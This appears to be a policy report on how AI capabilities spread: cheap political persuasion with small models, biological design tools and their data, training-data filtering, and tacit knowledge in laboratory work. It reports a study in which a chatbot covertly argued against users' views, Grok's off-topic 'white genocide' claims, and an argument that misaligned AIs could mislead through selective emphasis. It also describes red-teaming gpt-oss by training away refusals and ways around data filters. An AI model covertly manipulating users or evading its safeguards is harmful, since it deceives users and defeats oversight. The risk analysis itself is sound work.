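An AI model needs far less computation to argue with someone about politics than to work alone for hours. Researchers have made a small open-weight model about as persuasive as a leading closed model from 2024, and today's closed models rarely refuse to argue for a political position. Getting people to listen is harder. In the best field experiment so far, eight weeks of quiet persuasion by a chatbot barely changed people's views.

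### What the experiments measure

These studies measure persuasion as the difference in average agreement between two groups. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, then randomly assign some to talk to a chatbot that argues for the statement, while a control group chats about something neutral. Everyone then answers again. If the first group now averages 60 and the control group 50, the effect is 10 percentage points.

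The result is the same whether the arguments were true or false, so it doesn't distinguish fair persuasion from manipulation, which works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. It also doesn't show whether people will act on their new opinion, or how many would have had the conversation without being paid.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people in Britain. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The table shows how much each change added to a model's persuasive effect.

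| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts, open models | 2.3 |
| The same method, closed models | 0.6 |
| Training on successful conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a single message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

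To isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open models of different sizes the same basic training in conversation. Closed models showed no clear trend with size, probably because their developers post-train them differently. Two versions of GPT-4o, which are the same size according to outside estimates, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute.

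Personal information helped surprisingly little. Giving the models details such as a person's age, politics and reasons for holding an opinion never added more than one point. A company with detailed data on voters therefore has less of an advantage than many people feared.

Size also matters little for single messages, such as a social media post. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested short texts by 24 models and by human writers on 25,982 Americans, some of whom saw no text. A model with 7 billion parameters was about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the leading models of the time. The best-fitting curve predicted that a model 100 times larger than these two would be only 1.25 points more persuasive. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently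 and stayed on topic, which the leading models already did every time.

Studies differ somewhat on whether conversation helps. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly better than a generic one. The *Science* experiments found that conversation does help, and they are better evidence because they were much larger. Both studies suggest that tailoring adds little.

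### How a small model caught up

The method that worked best on open models began with 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change someone's mind. Hackenburg's team used the change in each person's opinion to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply would be. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one.

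With this help, the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 6 points to 9. This open-weight model from Meta is small enough to run on a laptop, yet it became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The experiments ended in May 2025, so matching that version took at most nine months. By then OpenAI had released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which was more persuasive and moved people by almost 12 points.

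However, the small model relied on the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's paid service. Someone who wanted to avoid OpenAI would have to train an open-weight reward model instead. This is probably feasible, since today's best open models are far more capable than the GPT-4o of 2024, but the experiment did not test it.

Closed models gained less from the reward model, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to help much. The method therefore narrows the gap between followers and leaders.

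Persuasive models tended to make more factual claims, and more of the claims were wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10. A fact-checking model rated 62% of these claims as accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the reward model also lowered the open models' accuracy by about two percentage points.

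False claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model asked for many facts may run out of reliable ones.

### From a published method to a working persuader

Roughly speaking, model size adds little to persuasiveness, cheap further training adds a lot, and the method is public. Anyone should therefore be able to build a capable persuader soon after publication, though the training costs more than it appears to.

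Larger models do tend to be more persuasive. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 50 times as much compute to train as the smallest, which the trend suggests adds around three points. The reward model gave the smallest model about the same gain. If training costs fall 8.4-fold a year, as in the earlier worked example, they take about 22 months to fall fiftyfold, so a developer on a fixed budget would have to wait that long to get the same gain from a larger model.

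The further training needed data from real people. Hackenburg's group paid participants about £12 an hour in a later study. At that rate, 56,283 conversations of nine minutes each would cost about £100,000, not counting time spent on survey questions. A state or political party could easily afford this, but most individuals could not.

Changing a model's instructions costs nothing, but finding out whether a change helps takes experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave models the same instruction to use facts and evidence. The instruction seemed to make Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but it made OpenAI's models less persuasive in both experiments. GPT-5's persuasive effect fell from 20 points to 11.

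A computer can check whether a hacking attempt succeeded, but testing whether an argument persuades requires people. The companies behind popular chatbots have by far the most conversations to learn from, while a newcomer has to pay for each one. However, ordinary chats don't include a measure of the user's opinion before and after.

Researchers can make it harder for others to train persuasive models by withholding their data. UK AISI does not allow the research group to share most transcripts from its newer experiments, partly because transcripts that show how much each person's views changed could help with such training. A well-funded organization could still run its own experiments, so withholding the data would only add time and cost.

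Many users don't need special training. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) found that 10,000 ordinary training examples made a small Llama model as persuasive as the version Meta had post-trained itself. Closed models are also easy to use for politics. Chen and colleagues held thousands of conversations with models from four companies, and a model refused to argue its side in only one of them.

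Closed models are stricter about extreme views, though this varies by company. FAR.AI, a safety research group, reports in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people to support things like mass murder, but Gemini 3 Pro nearly always did. Open weights therefore matter most to people whose message the stricter companies would block.

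Nobody has tested persuasion regularly enough to say how many months open models are behind closed ones. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared one of each in a side experiment. DeepSeek V3.2, which has open weights, shifted people's opinions by 0.56 standard deviations, a unit based on how much opinions vary from person to person. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer closed model, shifted them by 0.82. The estimates are uncertain enough that the true difference could be much smaller.

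### Newer models, and what lasts

Experiments in 2026 show that leading models can persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the models did 4.6 points better. The models also outperformed professional canvassers.

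The models' advantage came from how much they wrote. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models' messages as short and slow as the debaters', the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. Small open models can also write quickly, so they could have the same advantage as the leading models.

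The experiments show little sign of a sudden jump like the one in hacking in April. According to Import AI (2026), the most persuasive models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4. Chen and colleagues do attribute models' advantage over campaign adverts to recent gains in general ability, but they rely partly on a comparison with an earlier study, which had found older models no better than adverts. In one of their comparisons, chatbots raised support for an immigration policy by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video.

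The post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a model much stronger than today's could mislead people without lying, by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. It would have even more influence if it also controlled what information people saw. No current experiment can rule this out. If models became this persuasive, the leaders could gain an advantage that a small model with a reward model would not match.

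Most of the effect wears off. When the researchers contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the *Science* experiments, around 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote, or keep talking to them.

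A change of opinion is also a poor predictor of what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots that asked people in Britain to sign real petitions. The chatbots raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Using facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective way to get signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already agreed with the cause.

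The pattern was similar for donations. In the study with the canvassers, a chatbot raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence for each £1 participants could give, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. None of these experiments measured how people voted.

### The cost of an audience

In the experiments against experts, a typical conversation had six replies of about 300 words each. That would cost about one cent, or a few cents if the model reasons before it answers, at the prices quoted earlier for Kimi K2 Thinking. Drafting and scoring 12 replies for each one sent would cost perhaps 15 cents.

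The same conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. At £12 an hour, each participant's time cost £2.80, a few hundred times as much as the model. A campaign wouldn't normally pay voters to chat, so it would need another way to get them to talk for that long.

Velez and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that people already use could get round this problem. They built one and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally. They chose basic income because few people have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money.

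After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the message. The researchers then gave all users an economics news story and suggested topics to discuss, but 40% of the group still had not come across the message by the end of the eight weeks.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open argument |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point (could be chance) | 21 points |

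Limited reach explains only part of the difference. Passing remarks also seem to be less persuasive than a real discussion. Even among people who received the hidden messages, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of one open argument. The hidden messages were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open argument. Users whose conversations offered more openings got more than twice as many of these messages but were no more persuaded.

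A company could push harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with this restrained approach, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. xAI's Grok drew attention in May 2025 when it went much further, bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

The experiment could understate what a determined company might achieve, because the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade. It could also overstate the effect, because they paid people to use the chatbot and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. They expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

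People sometimes raise politics with chatbots themselves. UK AISI found that 13% of eligible British voters had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. But these conversations are a tiny share of chatbot use. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Only about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote.

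For mass persuasion, a large audience can make up for a weak message. An open argument that wins over 21 in every 100 people would persuade 2,100 people in 10,000 conversations, while a hidden message that wins over one in every 100 would persuade 10,000 of a chatbot's million users. The one-point effect could be chance, but if real, it could matter in a close election. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but highly persuasive messages are rarely that many times more persuasive than average ones.

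### What is known about real campaigns

Real influence operations have used AI for years. By 2024, OpenAI had confirmed that several states had used its models to build and run covert campaigns. These operators used a closed service, so they did not have to wait for open models to catch up. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite more recent reports of political campaigns and covert operations using AI to hold two-way text conversations with the public. American campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, so they already have a way to reach voters.

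These reports show that people are using AI to persuade, but not how many people it has persuaded. When the *Science* study came out, AISI said there was little evidence of anyone using conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. This is only weakly reassuring, because covert operators hide their work and nobody can compare their targets with a control group.

In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon argues that AI is unlikely to influence election results much in the near future. He is more worried about a slow loss of trust in institutions, which these experiments do not measure.

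The evidence so far suggests that an audience is harder to get than a persuasive model. That favours companies with popular chatbots, and campaigns that already have voters' phone numbers, over someone who has only downloaded a model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues expect online platforms to check users' identities more strictly as AI improves. This would make it harder for an outsider to reach people through fake accounts, but it wouldn't stop a company from changing what its chatbot tells users.

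## Specialised and withheld data

Good biological data can be much harder to replace than transcripts of persuasive conversations, but training a model on it often takes little compute. Data therefore matters more than compute for the spread of biological design tools. These are AI models trained on the sequences or structures of biological molecules instead of ordinary text.

A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids, so a computer can store it as a string of letters. Some tools learn to predict missing letters in millions of these strings. They can then estimate whether a mutation would damage a protein, or write the sequence of a new one. Genome models such as Evo 2 do much the same with DNA. Other tools work with the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold predicts how a protein folds, and RFdiffusion designs proteins to fit a chosen target. Drug developers use such tools to find treatments,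 but someone could also use them to alter a virus.

### When data sets the pace

AlphaFold took about 10²⁰ operations to train, and GPT-3 about a thousand times more, according to Pilz and colleagues. The largest training runs for biology models take about 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models, puts the cost of a run that size in the high millions of dollars. A run the size of AlphaFold's needs a ten-thousandth of the computation, so it should cost less than $1,000. The experiments leading up to it cost more, but many university groups could still afford them, so cheaper chips would hardly change who can build such a tool.

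Epoch AI concludes that the availability and quality of data limit progress more than compute does. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that compute is also a doubtful guide to which tools are risky. A reporting threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the lower of the two discussed earlier, would miss even the largest biology-specific runs in the survey.

How fast a tool spreads depends on where its data comes from. Much of the data is public. The most widely used source, the Protein Data Bank, holds protein structures that anyone can download, and at least 159 of the surveyed models trained on it. A capability that needs only public data can spread about as fast as other groups can copy the method, which took about seven months for AlphaFold 2. About one in five of the surveyed models was made by further training an existing model rather than starting from scratch.

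Other data is expensive because someone has to measure it. To learn how mutations affect a protein, for instance, a laboratory may make thousands of slightly different versions and test each one. Drug companies own large collections of such results and rarely publish them. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, expects private data to widen the gap between open and proprietary tools. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company, attributes substantial gains in its newest system to unreleased data and methods. Outsiders can't use the system either, so they can't distil it or measure how far open tools lag behind it.

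Automation could make measurements cheaper. In a collaboration with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments, using the results of each round to plan the next. Teran reports that experts think the most important development likely in the next two to five years is a version of this cycle in which the model also retrains on the results. The owners of automated laboratories would benefit first, and everyone else would have to wait until the owners published the data or the equipment became cheap.

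The third kind is data that a developer has, or could easily get, but deliberately leaves out of training. Leaving it out can slow the spread of a capability only until someone puts the data back.

### How many tools are open, and how many have safeguards

The most quoted figures about misuse come from the *Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which Webster and colleagues published in 2025 for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers found 1,131 tools, selected 367 that might be at the frontier, and assessed 57 of these in detail (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). They rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

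The figures for safeguards come from Epoch AI. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3% of over 360 models had any safeguards. The later survey of 1,196 models found almost the same share. Bengio and colleagues cite both the Index and the 2025 study.

| Finding | Tools counted | Original study |
|---|---|---|
| 23% rated high concern | 57 | Global Risk Index |
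| 61.5% of the high-concern tools fully open source | 13 | Global Risk Index |
| 82.5% with at least one open-source component | 57 | Global Risk Index |
| Fewer than 3% with safeguards | Over 360 | Villalobos and Atanasov |
| 3.2% with documented safeguards | 1,196 | Epoch AI's later survey |
| 23% with open weights | 1,196 | Epoch AI's later survey |

The 61.5% is eight tools out of 13, so it is less precise than it sounds. The researchers also assessed how mature and available each tool was, so being open may have helped some tools get a Red rating. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), reports a more useful result from the Index, which found no correlation between a tool's dangerous abilities and how accessible it was. Developers were apparently not withholding the riskier tools.

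The 3.2% figure overstates how common safeguards are among specialised tools, because the survey also counted leading general-purpose language models. These made up more than half of the models with safeguards. Excluding them, only 1.4% of the models had any.

The share of models with open weights, 23%, understates how easily the tools can spread. About 46% of the models come with their training data and 28% with their training code. When a training run costs a few hundred dollars, someone who has both can make the weights themselves. This is rarely possible with large language models, so keeping their weights secret is a much stronger barrier.

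### What the tools cannot yet do

According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. The nearest result involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers used the AI models Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes modelled on one small bacteriophage, and 16 of them produced working viruses. Longer sequences from Evo 2 often lack the large-scale organisation of natural genomes. Models are also poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses unlike those they were trained on. Teran notes that small tools built for one task still outperform large general ones at that task.

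Being able to design a protein also does not make someone able to cause an epidemic. A dangerous virus has to replicate, spread between people and evade immunity at the same time, and a tool that improves one property may worsen another. The user needs a laboratory and enough knowledge of biology to choose a sensible goal and recognise a bad answer. GovAI therefore thinks some tools may do more to make deadlier attacks possible for skilled people than to help novices.

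These design tools also used to require programming. Coding agents now do much of that work. A researcher can describe a goal, and the agent installs the tool, runs it and fixes the errors. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) treats the combination of agents and tools as a separate risk. Scientists told Teran that the safeguards on closed agents often block even legitimate work, but people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight agent. Whether people who cannot program can use design tools may therefore depend on how quickly general AI coding ability spreads, even though the tools themselves are specialised.

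### Training a model without dangerous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can publish a language model's weights without publishing dangerous knowledge. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on a full text collection and others on a filtered version.

The filter first flagged the roughly 8% of documents that contained at least two listed terms, such as "pathogen". In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every flagged document. In a milder one, they used a small language model to return harmless documents to the data for the last stage of training. The small model used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

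The researchers tested what the models had learned with harmless questions about related subjects, such as laboratory techniques in virology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the published set, so they removed questions whose answers other models could guess without reading the question. In a harder version, where the model had to judge each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than random guessing. Their scores on other subjects did not fall.

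The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific text from the filtered field, but the models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

This is a strong result compared with earlier methods, but the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier. Someone with a bigger budget could train for much longer. Training the model on everything the filter removed would take roughly 8% of the original training, or about $8 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, if the removed documents were of average length. An attacker who knew which documents mattered would need far less training.

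The filter can also be bypassed without training. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered ones. A model with web search could find such passages itself. They argue that a person could find them too, so the model would add little. This seems right for a single fact, but less so for a plan that combines hundreds of papers.

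Another technique, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It stopped models from using passages on that subject in the prompt, but further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid this. Filtering withstood that training, so the two methods partly make up for each other's weaknesses. Both methods failed, even in combination, when the researchers retrained a model and also gave it the relevant passage.

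The models were small by current standards, and the questions tested recall of facts. A much larger model might use the biology that remained to infer some of what the filter removed. *Deep Ignorance* tested only one model size, so it cannot show whether this would happen.

### The viruses missing from Evo 2

Evo 2's developers tried the same approach with a genome model. They trained it on about nine trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, but left out viruses known to infect humans. They then published the weights.

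Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from 110 harmful human viruses. The model gained a modest ability to recognise variants of one virus that escape the immune system. Excluding such data from the original training therefore did not stop people who had the data from adding some of this ability later, though recognising known variants is far from designing a new one.

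*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) sets out a broader way to test such exclusions, using a smaller version of Evo 2. One test checks whether further training on some of the missing viruses also improves the model's handling of others. Another checks whether the model's internal values contain information about mutations and virulence, which may be present even if normal output doesn't reveal it. A developer who skips these tests and checks only the model's output could wrongly conclude that the exclusion had worked.

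The larger weakness is that the excluded sequences are available elsewhere. At least 38 of the models in Epoch AI's survey were trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. An exclusion like Evo 2's makes misuse less convenient, but it would slow a capable group much more if the data were hard to get.

In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra of RAND proposes restricting data at its source through tiers of access, so that only legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse. This would hinder research, because biologists have made rapid progress partly by sharing data freely. Restrictions would also come too late for sequences that thousands of people have already downloaded. They could work better for expensive measurements that nobody has made yet, such as those from large studies of what makes a virus spread more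 easily.

### Two open releases

OpenAI and Moonshot each removed some dangerous material before releasing a large open-weight model. OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o to remove hazardous biology from the training text for gpt-oss-120b. It also roughly halved the share of several general biology datasets.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with expert staff and at least a million dollars for computing. They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without hurting its general ability. They then trained one version on biology questions, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

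The biology version improved substantially. Much of the gain came from the model no longer refusing requests and using the browser, which does not show that it had learned new facts. It still scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on nearly every test, and was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The hacking version barely improved. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that neither version reached its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

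The study gives little evidence of whether the filter helped. Halving the general biology data had no clear effect. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not reduced its biology data in this way. A model can still learn a subject from half as much data. Wallace and colleagues did not run the more informative experiment, which would have been to train gpt-oss on the documents the filter removed and measure how much its scores rose.

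When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from training so that the release would not extend what freely available models can do. Constantin reports four scores from Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit flaws in real software. The scores are all consistent with a test of 21 tasks, although Moonshot may have used more.

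| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

If that is right, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal, a difference that could easily be chance. The released version still solved ten more tasks than its predecessor. Even if the drop is real, the removal kept little capability from attackers, since DeepSeek's open model scored higher than the released version. Independent tests support this, with AISI finding the released model about as good as Claude Mythos 5 at attacking networks.

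### Why facts may be easier to withhold than skills

Biological facts often come from experiments, and a model cannot derive them by reasoning alone. For example, it cannot work out which mutation made a virus more infectious in a particular study. It has to read the result, either during training or while answering a question. If a developer removes the text from the training data thoroughly enough, the model will not know the result, and an attacker will have to find the text. The developer must filter most of a field, however, because the same fact can appear in many papers.

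Hacking relies much more on general programming skill, which no developer can remove without ruining the model for programmers. An attacker can also rebuild the more specialised skills by having the model practise on real software, even without the removed documents. The gpt-oss results fit this account. Most of the hacking version's failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early, so more hacking puzzles helped little.

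However, the evidence for the contrast is thin. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. If Moonshot removed hacking material only at that stage, any such material in K3's original training data remained. O'Brien's group filtered the text from the beginning. Filtering may have worked better in their study because they did it earlier, or because their models were hundreds of times smaller, rather than because biology is different.

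Kimi K3 is a problem for the explanation, because it was good at programming but poor at writing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers. If so, its training data would have contained few examples of exploits, because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. That would mean that missing data held back K3's hacking, and that a closed developer's filters can slow rivals as well as customers. But K3.1 Pro caught up within three months despite Moonshot's cuts. Either better general skills made up for the missing examples, or the cuts left plenty of useful material.

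A fair test would be to train pairs of models of the same size from scratch, one without virology text and one without hacking text, and then give both the same amount of further training. If the explanation is right, practice at ordinary programming should restore much of the hacking skill, while training on general biology should not restore the virology knowledge. The explanation would be wrong if a model that programmed well stayed weak at hacking, or if the virology knowledge returned without the removed text. The Evo 2 result doesn't refute the explanation, because those researchers supplied the kind of data that was missing.

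Even a perfect filter slows the spread only if other developers use one too. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. An attacker who found gaps in gpt-oss's knowledge could download a different model.

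## Biological assistance: skills that instructions do not convey

Someone who has an open-weight model and all the facts an experiment requires still has to make the experiment work. Open-weight models now beat human experts on written questions about laboratory problems, and they seem to be no further behind closed models in biology than in other fields. Getting results in the laboratory is much harder than answering written questions. In the largest trial so far, beginners with leading AI models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than beginners with only the internet.

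The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, but the trial's records suggest that bad advice from the models was also to blame.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge. They write for SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk.

Bodily skill is muscle memory and other physical experience, such as measuring tiny volumes of liquid or handling cells without contaminating them. Experts use judgement to work out why an experiment failed, and they could put much of that judgement into words but often haven't. Team knowledge belongs to a group whose members are used to working together, so no single person could write all of it down.

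Jia and colleagues also estimate how long various laboratory skills take to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Spotting common problems, such as contamination | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
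| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

These are opinions, not measurements, from scientists with about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. If they are roughly right, beginners can learn basic physical skills fairly quickly, but judgement takes years. That is a problem for anyone relying on tacit knowledge as a safeguard, because a language model is better suited to helping with judgement, such as explaining why an experiment failed, than to guiding someone's hands.

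### What weapons programmes found difficult

The best-known argument that tacit knowledge slows the spread of weapons is about nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded from the history of national programmes and interviews with designers that designers relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and from tests. If all design work stopped and the last designers died without training successors, a country that wanted the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

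The early history of nuclear weapons fits this view. The Soviet Union had spies' descriptions of the American bomb, and Britain had scientists who had helped build it, yet both needed years of further work. But much of that time went into producing the nuclear material, so we can't tell how much of the delay was due to missing know-how.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a similar case for biology in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which covers several state programmes and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She puts more weight on how people worked together. Programmes did better when experienced staff stayed for years and could talk freely to each other, and secrecy made both harder. Aum Shinrikyo had money and members with scientific training, but its biological attacks failed.

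Her argument is mainly about team knowledge, which a downloaded model cannot supply. MacKenzie and Spinardi focus mostly on judgement. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* emphasises bodily skill, arguing that people learn delicate procedures from a mentor at the bench and that reading is no substitute.

History is a limited guide. There have been few programmes, they failed for many reasons, and none had AI models to help. Governments also wanted large quantities of dependable weapons. Jia and colleagues point out that the simplest route to harm requires only basic laboratory skills, which many students and amateurs already have.

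### How much a model can put into words

In December 2025, RAND published a direct reply to the argument from tacit knowledge, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025). Brent and McKelvey warn that safety assessments based on this argument may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. They also examine past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses, and use these cases to list elements of technical success that a model can describe in words.

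They then questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the models' guidance accurate. One was Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone could already download a model with this ability.

This is good evidence that judgement is less tacit than it seems. If a beginner can learn from a model what to look for when a step fails, they may not need a mentor for that part. But Brent and McKelvey tested only the models' output and did not test whether a beginner could follow it. The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can learn difficult practical work alone, but people who tried something similar and gave up are unlikely to appear in such a study.

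The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. RAND's reply is most convincing about judgement, and Ouagrham-Gormley's history about teams. Only experiments can show how much a lack of physical skill holds beginners back once they have good instructions.

### A written test of virology

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) explains that 57 expert virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions, many of them based on problems from their own experiments. The questions cover practical troubleshooting, and many include images. The test leaves out openly hazardous material.

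Each question lists 4 to 10 statements. To get a question right, a person or model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Four statements give 2⁴ = 16 possible answers and ten give 1,024, so guessing rarely works.

Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They answered about 22% of the questions correctly. They could score this low even if they judged most individual statements correctly. If a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time, the chance of getting all five right is 0.74⁵, or about 22%.

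When the test came out, GPT-4o did better than 53% of the experts, and OpenAI's o3 was in the 95th percentile. A year later, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. On five-statement questions, that score would mean judging about 88% of statements correctly instead of 74%.

AI Frontiers concluded that such models raise the risk of an attack by orders of magnitude, because they could give hundreds of millions of people the skills of a few hundred leading virologists. This assumes that anyone with access to a model can get results. The test measures judgement, and only on questions in which an expert has already described the problem clearly, whereas a beginner at the bench may not know which details to mention.

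Models do worse when they have to find the relevant details themselves. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, but even the best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the marking criteria. When given a one-sentence hint, the agents often showed that they had the knowledge. *LABBench2* (2026), another biology benchmark, used more realistic tasks than its predecessor, and models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46%.

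### Beginners at a computer

Early studies found that models gave people little help. Chan and colleagues describe an OpenAI study in which 100 participants planned tasks related to biological threats. Access to GPT-4 improved their accuracy at most slightly, and the difference could have been due to chance. In a RAND exercise, teams with language models produced attack plans no more workable than those of teams without the models.

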